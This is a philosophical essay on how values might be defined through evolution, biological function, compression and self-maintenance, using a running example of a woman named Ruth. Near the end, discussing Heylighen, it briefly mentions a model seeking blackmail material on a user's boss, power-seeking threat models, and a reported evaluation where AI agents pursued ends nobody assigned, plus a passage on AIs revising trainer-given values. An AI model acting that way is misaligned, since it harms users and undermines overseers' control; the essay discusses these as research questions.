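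Contraception most clearly separates people's own ends from reproduction. Selection could work without giving people any interest in having descendants, because people who wanted sex and felt tenderness toward infants usually had children and looked after them. Reliable contraception breaks this connection. Ruth can have a sex life without having children, and give her tenderness to her father and her sister's children. Her dispositions still work much as they did in her ancestors, but they no longer lead to the reproduction that made them spread.

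Biologists measure that result by inclusive fitness, which takes relatives' offspring into account as well as one's own. In a simple version, a son or daughter counts for 1/2, and a niece or nephew who would not have survived or been born without your help counts for 1/4. If Ruth would otherwise have raised two children, her decision costs her

2 × 1/2 = 1

To make up for this, she would have to help her sister raise four children that the sister would not otherwise have had, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. A chocolate habit that gives Ruth diabetes at sixty barely lowers her fitness, because she would have finished having children long before then. If an error is whatever lowers fitness, her considered decision is a far bigger error than the habit she regrets.

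Dearnaley defines human values by people's adaptations rather than by fitness, so tenderness and a love of parks count for their own sake. But Ruth's sweet tooth is an adaptation too, so he needs a reason to call it a mistake. He points out that most people who love sugar also don't want to die of it, and that overriding an instinct after thinking it over is itself adaptive in an intelligent species.

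But Ruth used the same capacity for reflection when she decided not to have children. If reflection has authority because it tends to raise fitness, it has none in this case. It may have authority for another reason, perhaps because it is how Ruth makes up her own mind. In that case, evolution explains where the capacity came from but doesn't supply the standard for identifying her true values.

### Definitions based on the mechanism

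If fitness is the wrong standard, we could look for values in the mechanisms that selection produced. Two earlier proposals do this. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, begins with the fact that no organism can observe its own lifetime fitness. It can experience rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, and selection favors creatures whose rewards steer them well. Sotala uses a formal version of this idea by Singh and colleagues. An agent with the reward function r lives in an environment e, drawn from a range of environments E, and has a life history h with fitness F(h). The optimal reward function is

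r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

The best reward function is the one that gives its owners the highest average fitness across the environments in E. It need not reward fitness itself. In one simulation, agents could do nothing to raise their fitness during the first half of their lives, and the best reward function rewarded them in that period for learning simple skills they would need later. Such an agent practices because practice is rewarding and has no goal of raising its fitness.

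Reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from rewards, also distinguishes reward from value. The value of a state s is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, given how it behaves:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Walking into a kitchen with chocolate in the cupboard can have a high value before Ruth has eaten anything.

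Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. The good or bad feelings attached to these concepts make up at least part of the brain's value function, and people can come to value the concepts for their own sake. A value is intrinsic in Sotala's sense if it keeps its appeal after the original reward has gone, and instrumental if it doesn't. Suppose Ruth first liked solitude because it got her away from a noisy family. If she still loves it thirty years after leaving home, it is an intrinsic value. Her resolution to give up sugar is only instrumental if it would fade as soon as her colleagues stopped praising it.

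The definition also fits cases where an aversion outlasts the conditions that made it useful. Sotala discusses a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong, but the reasons they give, such as the risk of birth defects, don't fit the story. Sotala explains their reaction by a strong negative feeling attached to the concept of incest, perhaps because of an evolved aversion. Even if selection favored the aversion because inbred children tend to be less healthy, these people value avoiding incest itself.

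This account does better than fitness on the ownership test, because the feelings are Ruth's own. It also allows for some error. Sotala cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. He counts mainly liking as a sign of value, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If Ruth keeps reaching for chocolate without liking it, the craving doesn't show that she values it.

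If Ruth does like it, the definition gives no settled answer. Chocolate then has a positive feeling attached to it, and being someone who eats it every evening has a negative one. Sotala acknowledges that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires (desires about what to desire). He also suspects that a person who thinks through conflicting intuitions may end up with different values depending on which conflict she considers first.

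In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) look for a foundation for human values that people share with other animals. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. For the mammalian part, they use a list of seven emotional systems from a book by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Lust and care are separate systems, and neither is a desire for descendants. Both can operate normally in Ruth's childless life.

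Sarma and Hay propose these systems as an AI's starting assumptions about human values, not as a complete account of them. The AI would then refine the assumptions by watching how people behave. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behavior can't reveal values without assumptions that come from elsewhere. But the assumptions are too general to settle much. Ruth would have the same seven systems as a sister who wanted four children, so the systems alone can't tell the AI how many children Ruth wants.

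Sarma and Hay hope that many conflicts of value will turn out to be shallower than they look. In their example, two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one wants Indian food while the other wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both. Many disputes are probably like this, but if Ruth's husband wanted a child and she didn't, it is harder to see what would satisfy them both.

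Both papers are preliminary. Sotala promised follow-up work to make his framework specific enough to yield new predictions, and Sarma and Hay promised further papers on the details they had left out. Nine years later, Dearnaley still saw no widely accepted replacement for CEV.

### Can an evolutionary origin discredit a value?

All three proposals use evolution to help identify what people value. Dale and Saad examine arguments that use it to cast doubt on those values. In a thought experiment they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species is native there), but you no longer have good grounds for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. According to these arguments, selection shaped our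 values by favoring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was good, so we aren't justified in holding them.

Some debunking arguments target all our moral values, while others target only a few, such as selfishness or a preference for our own species. Dale and Saad think those that target all our values are arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. They stress that debunking arguments in general are extremely controversial. But even a doubtful argument can reasonably lower our confidence in a value.

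Whether this threatens Ruth's values depends on what would make them correct. Dale and Saad draw a comparison with etiquette. Nobody can debunk a rule of etiquette by explaining where it came from, because people's attitudes determine what the rules are. The philosopher Sharon Street defends a similar view of morality, that moral facts depend only on people's attitudes. If Ruth's values are like this, their origin doesn't threaten them.

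Dale and Saad argue that such views don't give complete protection. Suppose what is right for a person is whatever she would still accept after careful reflection with full information. She now believes wasting food is always wrong, but she would give it up after such reflection because of certain facts about evolution. Evidence of those facts is then evidence against her belief, even though the standard comes from her own attitudes.

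The same fact can therefore explain why Ruth has a value and weaken her grounds for it. Suppose she feels guilty about giving her parents no grandchildren, then reads that selection favored people who felt this way. This helps explain why the guilt is so persistent, but if she had taken it as a sign that she was wronging her parents, she now has less reason to trust it. Her affection for them may have the same kind of origin, but learning this needn't weaken it, because the affection isn't a judgment about anything.

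If we defined true values as the ones selection favored, evolution could make a value correct, and selection would be a perfect guide to true values. But if we defined "native to Australia" as "what the pill makes people call native to Australia", the pill would be a perfect guide too, and we would have learned nothing about trees. Dearnaley avoids this mistake by presenting his definition as a description of what people value, without claiming that they are right to value it. As a result, Ruth can't use the definition to decide whether to listen to her guilt.

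Dale and Saad see a similar problem for AI systems. An AI that takes debunking arguments seriously could apply them to the values its trainers gave it, since people often influence others' values in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because a wrong change could make a safe system dangerous.

They also note that people may want debunking arguments to be taken into account, and an AI that serves their preferences would then have to do so. But people may differ about this. Once Ruth knows where her guilt came from, she might decide that it should not influence how she lives. A friend with the same guilt and the same information might decide to keep it as part of being a good daughter. Both women inherited the guilt from the same history of selection, so if it misleads Ruth but not her friend, the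 reason must be a difference between the women themselves.

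## Can a purpose be found in how a thing is arranged now?

That difference might lie in the women's present makeup. If so, we could find Ruth's true values by examining her as she is now, without knowing anything about her ancestors. Philosophers usually discuss this possibility using an imaginary accident in a swamp.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boorse had made a similar point in 1976 with rabbits that form by accident.

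Swampman's heart pumps blood and seems to be for pumping blood. But it doesn't descend from earlier hearts that pumped, so on the selected-effect account it has no function. Philosophers who use such functions to explain what thoughts are about must also say that Swampman has no beliefs or desires. On their view, if the same accident produced a copy of Ruth, the copy would eat chocolate at nine and seem to wish she hadn't, but she wouldn't actually want or regret anything.

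Some philosophers accept this result. Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car, identical except that the gas gauge doesn't respond to the amount of gas. He argues that the gauge can't have failed, because nobody designed it to do anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. He thinks we should correct our intuitions about Swampman's thoughts in the same way.

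Papineau (2022) gives a fuller defense in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*. A liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water. Papineau thinks a history of selection is essential to mental representation in the same way that being H₂O is essential to water, so Swampman only seems to have thoughts. Peter Schulte objects that being H₂O explains how water behaves, but a history of selection can't explain what Swampman's brain does, because his brain does the same things as Davidson's without that history.

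Papineau answers that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together across its members, but needn't explain how each member comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses and can swoop, because selection separately shaped each to catch insects in flight. Systems that represent the world also evolved many times, and they resemble one another for the same sort of reason.

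This is a good argument about how scientists should classify things, but it is less convincing about what someone values. Papineau concedes that if swamp creatures were common, selection would not be the essence of representation. Whether we should say that Ruth's copy regrets the chocolate would then depend on how many such copies there are, which seems to have little to do with her. The copy would presumably also feel the craving, since many philosophers think a person's conscious experience depends only on her physical state at the time. It is hard to see how she could feel a craving that wasn't for anything.

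Other philosophers define functions without referring to history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nanay's theory is roughly that a trait has the function of doing X if doing X would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this theory, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping. Piccinini counts as functions regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, reproduction and helping relatives. But a standard based on fitness or reproduction again counts against Ruth's decision not to have children.

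### Purpose as a short description

Ramana and colleagues look for a more general answer. Steve imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no empty space, and asks whether the pieces are supposed to fit. John thinks the pile has this purpose, although the pieces didn't have it while scattered among all the other driftwood. He gives the same answer for an identical pile that washes ashore by chance, because an account based on present arrangement has to treat identical piles alike.

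John's criterion comes from data compression. Any arrangement can be the output of a computer program, and some programs have the form

maximize objective(x) subject to constraints(x)

John says that if a program of this form can generate the arrangement in far fewer bits than programs of other forms, we can model the arrangement well as optimized for that objective.

Suppose a pile contains ten pieces, each in one of 1,024 possible positions. Since 1,024 = 2¹⁰, it takes 10 bits to specify one position and 100 bits to list all ten. Now suppose that a 30-bit program calculates which positions would leave the least empty space. The real pile isn't perfect, so each piece also needs a 2-bit correction, which picks out one of four spots close to the ideal one. The total is

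30 + 10 × 2 = 50 bits

This saves 50 bits. If each extra bit halves the weight we give a description, the optimizing description gets 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times the weight of the plain list.

As we scatter the wood, each correction has to pick out one spot from more possibilities, so it takes more bits. When the corrections average 7 bits per piece, the total is as long as the list and the advantage disappears. At 7.5 bits per piece, the corrections take 75 bits and the total is 105, which is longer than the list. Steve asks how close together the pieces must be before they are supposed to fit. John's answer is that the case for a purpose weakens gradually as the pieces move apart, until the pile looks like any other driftwood.

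The corrections also let us count some things as errors. In Dretske's storm-built car, the shortest description of the engine, wheels and fuel tank would probably be that they are optimized for driving, with a correction for the gauge. We could then call the gauge broken even though nobody designed it. The same approach might help with the kidneys of people on dialysis. A classification based only on what organs can do now would not count them as kidneys, but the rest of the body still fits a description on which kidneys clean the blood.

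The drawback is that some meaningless accidents seem to acquire a purpose. Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes things with an optimizer in their history from things whose structure only looks optimized. The universe contains so much gas that somewhere, for an instant, its particles will spell out "1+1=2". Random motion describes gas in general better, but the best description of that patch at that instant may be that it expresses a true equation. If present structure is enough to give Swampman's thoughts meaning, it seems to give the gas meaning too.

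Demski thinks we can choose either approach. He also suggests that the historical approach could include Swampman, as long as the history needn't be evolutionary. Swampman's brain would start correcting his thoughts against his surroundings as soon as he looked around, so his thoughts would soon have a history, whereas the gas would disperse. Ruth's copy might likewise begin without values and acquire some within days.

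### What the describer already knows

The driftwood program is only 30 bits long for someone who already knows the shapes of the pieces and has a short way of specifying empty space. Steve raises the related problem that we could also compress a rock by deriving it from the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed, even though a rock isn't for anything.

John replies that the laws of physics can themselves be written as an optimization, using the principle of least action. The relevant measure is how much a further objective shortens the description for someone who already knows the physics. For a rock, it probably shortens the description very little.

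But then the answer depends on the describer. The atoms in a salt crystal lie close to the arrangement with the lowest energy. Someone who knew no physics could describe the crystal much more briefly by treating low energy as its goal, while a physicist's description would be no shorter for it. Ramana accepts this kind of dependence. The starting point is subjective, but once we fix it, which description is shortest is objective.

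The programming language matters too. Switching languages changes the lengths by at most a constant, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, that constant can be arbitrarily large. A language that needed 60 extra bits to express maximization would reverse the result for the driftwood. Those 60 bits would hardly affect the result for John's other example, a neural network trained to play Go. Describing the network's size and training objective replaces much of an enormous list of weights and could save millions of bits, though a random remainder must still be listed.

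Ruth is at least as complicated as a Go network, so the choice of language probably won't determine whether she has goals, but it could determine which goals she has. We could describe her as pursuing only her health, and add a correction that treats the chocolate at nine as a mistake. A description that counts both health and chocolate as goals would need no correction, but may be almost exactly as long.

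### One behavior and two opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how far this problem extends. As before, a planner p and a reward function R fit Ruth's policy π if p(R) = π. Suppose R gives chocolate 1 and an apple 0, and Ruth's planner picks the option with the highest reward. She takes the chocolate. She also takes it if the signs are reversed, so that chocolate gets −1 and the apple still gets 0, and her planner picks the option with the lowest reward.

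This works for any planner. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Whenever (p, R) fits Ruth's behavior, (−p, −R) fits it too. If p is rational, −p is anti-rational.

The next step is to compare how simple the two pairs are. Let K(p, R) be the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. We can turn that program into one for the reversed pair by adding instructions that flip both signs. If these take c bits, then

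K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Flipping the signs again restores the original pair, so the same limit holds in the other direction and the two lengths differ by at most c. If a description of Ruth takes a million bits and the flips take 20 bits, a preference for simplicity gives us almost no reason to think she wants what she pursues rather than the opposite.

A similar argument covers the pair in which Ruth values nothing. We can start with the shortest program for a pair that fits her and add a little code that computes her policy by running the planner on the reward function. With a little more code, we can build a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward function, and set the reward function to zero. The resulting pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't remove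 the problem.

They only conjecture that a sensible reading of a person is much longer than these absurd ones. They argue that a sensible reading has to specify the size of every bias, and cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading also depends on judgments about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. The conjecture seems plausible, but the sign reversal doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible reading were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

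### A goal that every behavior satisfies

We could exclude the mirror images by requiring that an agent pursue its goals rationally. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a post about how far people are "utility optimizers", builds in this requirement. It compares the shortest program for an agent's behavior with the shortest utility function for which that behavior is optimal.

This raises a problem of its own. A function that gives every outcome 0 is extremely short, and every behavior is optimal for it because nothing scores higher. The post therefore adds the number of bits needed to single out the agent's actual behavior from all the other behaviors that the function makes optimal. What it calls an agent's telos is then

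telos = K(b) + C − (K(U) + S)

Here K(b) is the length of the program for the behavior, K(U) is the length of the utility function, and S is the extra length needed to single out the behavior. C is the fixed extra length needed to turn a behavior into a utility function that rewards that behavior.

Suppose a robot's behavior takes 1,000 bits and C is 20. The constant function takes only 5 bits but leaves nearly 1,000 for singling out the behavior (S), so the margin is about 15. If the robot collects paperclips skillfully, a function that counts paperclips might take 60 bits and leave only 100 for S, so the margin is 860. In the post's examples, an AI that maximizes paperclips has an enormous telos and a pocket calculator has almost none. People fall in between, because their goals aren't much simpler than their collection of evolved habits.

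This is a reasonable way to measure how goal-directed an agent is, but it can't tell us when Ruth makes a mistake. The utility function has to make everything she does optimal, so it has to reward the chocolate. The requirement that she be rational is also one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply. John's proposal is more flexible, because he expects that most optimized things "haven't been optimized 'all the way'". But to apply it to Ruth, we would still have to decide how far she falls short of her goals.

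### The intentional stance

John's proposal has much in common with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We do this when we play against a chess computer and ask what it wants with our bishop. The agent need not know the reasons we attribute to it. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) gives the example of behavior that comes from learning rather than planning. For Dennett, an observer can choose to take the stance, and it is more productive for some systems than for others.

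McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, formalize a version of this idea mathematically. Their observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and attributes to the system an imagined environment and a definition of success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behavior gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment can be very different from the real one, because it represents what the system believes.

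Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, every behavior is optimal. A stricter test for real agents could require an environment in which the system's behavior is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that all and only deterministic systems, whose inputs completely fix what they do, pass this test.

For any deterministic system, we can imagine an environment where success stays possible only if the system does exactly what it was going to do, so a vending machine meets the condition. A system that acts even slightly at random, as an animal might, can't meet it, because its behavior is a mixture of deterministic behaviors that would do just as well.

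The framework also shows how hard it is to separate what someone believes from what she wants. Suppose Ruth wants at least one letter to reach her sister. She has mailed one and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the mail is working. If it is, the letter has arrived and her goal is already met. If it isn't, only a courier will get through, so she should send a second letter by courier. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer may always update the beliefs attributed to an optimal system as if it had not yet succeeded. The observer could therefore say that Ruth is certain the mail has failed, which fits her behavior perfectly even though she thinks the mail is probably working.

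McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to rank the permissible attributions. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by its belief that any other action would ruin everything. They suspect that considering limits on memory and reasoning would help rank the attributions, but such limits complicate the framework. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), applies it to the absent-minded driver, a classic problem about deciding without memory. The best policy there is partly random, and no attributed beliefs update in the way the framework normally allows.

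### Looking inside

So far the observer has seen only Ruth's behavior, but the way she is arranged now includes her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what looking inside an agent can add. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she decides to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

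If Alice wants money, she might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she might estimate her chance from his confident manner and call when it is below one half. She calls in both cases, but anyone who could read her algorithm would know whether she wanted money or Bob.

Reading the algorithm helps only if the quantity labeled as her chance of winning is in fact an estimate of it, and brain states don't have labels. Suppose a scanner shows a burst of activity in Ruth's brain at nine in the evening. The activity might represent chocolate as good or the end of a tiring day, and we would need to know which before we could learn anything about her values from the scan. Many philosophers turned to functions to explain what such states represent, so we can't take their meaning for granted in a structural account.

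### Whether a heart is supposed to pump

Steve wonders whether a description of Swampman's heart, even if it were clearly the best one, would capture the idea that the heart is supposed to pump. Saying that a heart fits the pattern of something optimized for pumping is different from saying that it ought to pump. Ramana suggests that our background concerns supply the "ought", because we expect things that work for what we care about to keep working. That provides a standard, but one that comes from the people describing the heart.

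John warns against reading too much into the word "should". The spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 has the function of getting into cells, but nobody thinks it morally should. Basing functions on a history of selection doesn't yield a moral "should" either. As Papineau remarks, evolution has arguably designed our knuckles for hitting, but that doesn't show that we ought to hit anyone.

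We can therefore use a short description to find where a thing departs from a pattern, but this isn't enough for the ownership test. In the driftwood example, 20 bits of corrections measure how far the pile is from a perfect fit, but the pile is no worse off for being imperfect. Steve proposes that a thing has a function "for itself" only if the system it belongs to benefits when it performs that function. A hammer's function benefits the carpenter rather than the hammer. Swampman's heart meets the condition because it keeps him alive, even though he came into existence by accident.

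## Does keeping itself alive give an organism goals of its own?

Swampman's heart keeps his body alive, and his body keeps his heart alive by feeding it and repairing its cells. A pile of driftwood, by contrast, does nothing to replace a piece that floats away. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference explains how an organism can have goals of its own without a designer or a history of selection.

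In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for what they thought distinguishes living things. A cell is a network of chemical reactions that produces the cell's own parts. The reactions build a membrane, which forms the cell's boundary and keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue.

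A cell is open because it takes in food and gives off waste, but it is also closed because its parts produce one another. Montévil and Mossio (2015) object that the theory of autopoiesis never explains how it can be both, or which parts make up the closed loop.

### A heart, a flame and a hammer

A more exact version comes from Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. A type of part T has a function in a system S if and only if

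C1. T helps to maintain the organization of S,

C2. the organization of S helps to produce and maintain T, and

C3. S is differentiated, which means that it produces distinct parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and takes waste away. The body builds the heart and keeps it going, and it also produces lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different jobs. The heart's thump does nothing to maintain the body, so thumping isn't one of its functions.

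A candle flame meets the first two conditions. Its burning keeps the temperature high enough for more burning, vaporizes wax, and creates an air current that draws in oxygen. But Mossio and colleagues deny that anything in the flame has a function, because all its ingredients combine to produce a single pattern, the flame. In a cell, by contrast, separate structures have separate effects. The membrane keeps molecules at the right concentrations, while DNA serves as a template for new proteins.

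The third condition is less clear than the other two. Heating, vaporizing wax and drawing in air could be three contributions or three effects of one flame, and which they are seems to depend partly on how finely we describe the flame.

A hammer has distinct parts, but it didn't produce them, and driving nails wears it out. If a carpenter earns a living with the hammer and replaces its handle when it breaks, there is a loop of sorts, but the loop sustains the carpenter. Mossio and colleagues leave the question of tools for later work.

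The account has advantages over the earlier ones. Swampman's heart has a function from the start, because it is already keeping him alive. The account also explains why his heart continues to exist, which Cummins's causal roles don't. It also includes a standard, because an organism has to work in certain ways or it will stop existing. Mossio and colleagues therefore identify an organism's goals with the states in which it can continue to exist.

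The account can also allow for parts that fail. A heart too diseased to pump doesn't help maintain anything, but the definition covers types of parts, so we can judge this heart by what hearts do in bodies of the same kind. A part also doesn't have to be indispensable to have a function. Mossio and colleagues allow an organism to switch between "regimes of self-maintenance", different ways of organizing itself that all keep it going. Someone who loses a kidney can live with the other one, but both had a function when the person had two.

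But some things that maintain themselves don't seem to be for anything. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, describes a counterexample from Garson. After a panic attack, a person worries about having another, so she monitors her body and misreads ordinary sensations as danger. She also avoids the place where the attack happened, so she never learns that it was safe. The disorder produces both the vigilance and the avoidance, and each helps to sustain it in a different way. The three conditions seem to hold, but doctors regard panic disorder as a dysfunction. Ruth's cycle of chocolate and bad sleep may meet the conditions too.

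One could sensibly reply that the relevant system is the person, and that panic doesn't maintain her. But the three conditions alone don't justify choosing the person over the disorder.

### Doing better or worse

Staying alive is all or nothing. If a bacterium needs 2 units of sucrose to survive, it is just as alive with 3 units as with 10. So if its only standard is to keep producing itself, it has no reason to prefer 10. Yet bacteria swim toward higher concentrations of sucrose. Thompson (2011) says they do so because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less. He agrees that self-production alone can't explain this preference.

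Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, calls the missing ingredient adaptivity. An adaptive organism monitors and regulates its self-production, responding as conditions improve or deteriorate, well before they would kill it. The bacterium does this by changing direction when the concentration of food falls.

Adaptivity leaves more room for error. If a scientist adds a chemical that affects the bacterium's sensors exactly as sucrose does but provides no energy, the bacterium swims toward it and gradually starves. It has made a mistake by its own standard while it is still alive.

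Barrett argues that writers in this tradition still leave the nature of value unclear. The original theory was purely proscriptive, meaning that it ruled out whatever would end the process but recommended nothing else. Barrett finds it hard to tell whether the later versions go beyond this, even with adaptivity added. This matters for people because many different lives would keep Ruth alive and well, and a standard that only rules out the harmful ones doesn't identify which of the others she wants.

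The anthropologist Terrence Deacon asks how ends could have arisen before there were cells. In *Incomplete Nature* (2011) he imagines two chemical processes. In the first, molecules speed up one another's formation, but they eventually drift apart or use up the material around them. In the second, molecules assemble themselves into a shell, which can happen only where there are many of them. If the first process makes shell molecules as a by-product, a shell will tend to form around the reacting molecules and stop them from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the contents spill into fresh material, the reactions start again, and a new shell forms.

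Each process thus preserves the conditions for the other. Deacon calls the combination an autogen and thinks it already has a rudimentary goal. The autogen shows how a simple thing could come to repair itself, but it is less clear that the repair is good for the autogen, since every step is ordinary chemistry.

### What would count as a mistake for Ruth?

If Ruth's goal is to keep herself alive, her chocolate habit is a mistake once it threatens her health, and she thinks so too. But the habit would be just as much a mistake if she had weighed the risk and gladly accepted it.

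Her decision not to have children is not a mistake by this standard, since she can live without them. This is an improvement on the fitness standard. But her ovaries don't keep her alive either, so the account seems to imply that they have no function.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, defend the account against this objection by arguing that reproduction also maintains an organization, one that continues from parent to child, so ovaries and sperm have functions in the same sense as hearts. This extension seems reasonable for biology. But if Ruth's goals are those of an organization that includes her possible descendants, her decision again counts as a failure. Her goals could instead be those of the organization that lasts only as long as she does, but the account would then need a reason to prefer that organization when we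 are looking for her values.

Self-sacrifice is harder to explain this way. Ruth wrecks her back nursing her father, and she might run into a burning house to save him. If she died saving him, she would have failed completely by the standard of self-maintenance, even if she had known exactly what she was risking. Counting her family as part of what she maintains wouldn't cover every case, because she might also have done it for a stranger.

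Ruth also values things that make almost no difference to her survival, such as a tidy garden. A defender can use the idea of regimes to account for these. Mossio and colleagues count a part as contributing to an organization if that particular organization would not exist without it, even if the organism could survive in some other way. We might extend this to Ruth's way of living. Her solitude helps to maintain a life of work and quiet evenings, which in turn protects her solitude. She wants to keep this regime, and having children would move her to a different one.

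This is probably the best way to apply the account to Ruth, but if we count whatever sustains her present way of living, we must also count her habit of eating chocolate at nine. The chocolate helps her unwind, and her routine keeps it in the cupboard. Counting only what keeps her alive would exclude the habit, but it would also exclude the garden.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, distinguishes the conditions under which a thing has purposes of its own from the content of those purposes. Theories based on self-maintenance concentrate on the conditions, and he thinks they end up with a narrow view of the content. In his view, an agent pursues a way of life through many activities that fit together over its life cycle. Ruth's self-maintenance could then be part of why she can have goals at all, even if not all her goals are about survival.

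### Values as stand-ins for natural selection

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, tries to explain the content of values by combining self-maintenance with natural selection. He defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria that lead someone to consistently choose some options over others. On his account, values begin with autopoiesis, the process by which an organism produces and maintains itself. An organism needs a constant flow of resources and can easily die if something interrupts that flow, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad.

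An organism that relied on natural selection alone to weed out bad options would often die from them. Organisms therefore have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject bad options in advance. If an animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, the taste has rejected the berry before natural selection could eliminate the animal. More complex selectors let an organism avoid harm earlier. Pain makes you pull back from a thorny bush, but if you can see the bush and imagine the pain, you can walk around it. In people, the selectors also include feelings, beliefs and social norms, and conscious reflection lets a person choose goals beyond her present situation. Heylighen calls this ability autotely, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

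Selectors can be wrong, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Heylighen thinks selection removes organisms that systematically make such mistakes and adds further selectors that correct the cruder ones. The result is a collection of mechanisms that act locally and often conflict, and he denies that they add up to a single utility function. His example, which resembles Ruth's case, is that people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because it lets people adapt to changing circumstances.

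One selector may prevail in Ruth at nine o'clock and another the next morning, but that doesn't settle whether eating the chocolate is a lapse. We could decide by asking which choice does more for her fitness, but that standard would also count against her decision about children.

Heylighen mainly aims to contrast organisms with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He calls these models allopoietic, because they produce something other than themselves, and allotelic, because their goals come from someone else. Staff maintain a data center's electricity supply, and Heylighen says the model would do nothing to restore it if it failed. People select AI systems for being useful, so the models acquire preferences from human texts and feedback without having values of their own.

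Heylighen concludes that language models have no drive to survive or dominate. He also thinks they can't suffer, because their existence doesn't depend on any process that a prompt could threaten or support. Giving a model a robot body wouldn't change this, because a robot is mostly inert material that needs only its batteries charged. The dangers he recognizes come from people with bad intentions, models that flatter unstable users, and harmful steps toward harmless goals. For example, a model trying to save a user's job might look for blackmail material on the user's boss. He expects training and safeguards to handle such cases increasingly well.

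He also rejects two assumptions behind many warnings about AI. One is the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. The other is that almost any goal would lead an intelligent agent to seek power and remove obstacles, including people. Heylighen replies that an agent with a single goal would have to search through far too many possibilities. A chess game with about 30 options at each of 60 turns allows

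30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Language models avoid such a search by choosing plausible next words, and the texts they learned from make turning people into paperclips an implausible suggestion.

Nobody can examine that many sequences, but a single-minded agent doesn't have to. Deep Blue had one goal, looked only some moves ahead, and played very well. Human texts probably also teach unacceptable plans. Heylighen himself mentions that history is full of coups and poisonings, and people have written about these at length.

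More basically, a system can lack a drive to survive and still have ends that its users didn't give it. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection. If that is right, training could leave a model with selectors for whatever earned it rewards, which may differ from what a user wants. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had pursued ends nobody assigned them during a security evaluation. This counts against Heylighen's inference that systems which don't maintain themselves will have only the goals people give them, though it doesn't refute his account of where an organism's values come from or show that the agents cared about their own survival.

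### From functions to interests

Some environmental philosophers, known as biocentrists, think that even a tree has interests. They mean that things can be good or bad for the tree, whether or not it feels anything. According to Moosavi, they usually rely on what she calls the Function Argument:

(P1) Every living thing is directed toward goals, and its parts have functions that serve them.

(C) So every living thing has a good of its own.

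The roots of a tree have the function of absorbing water, for instance, so watering the tree is good for it.

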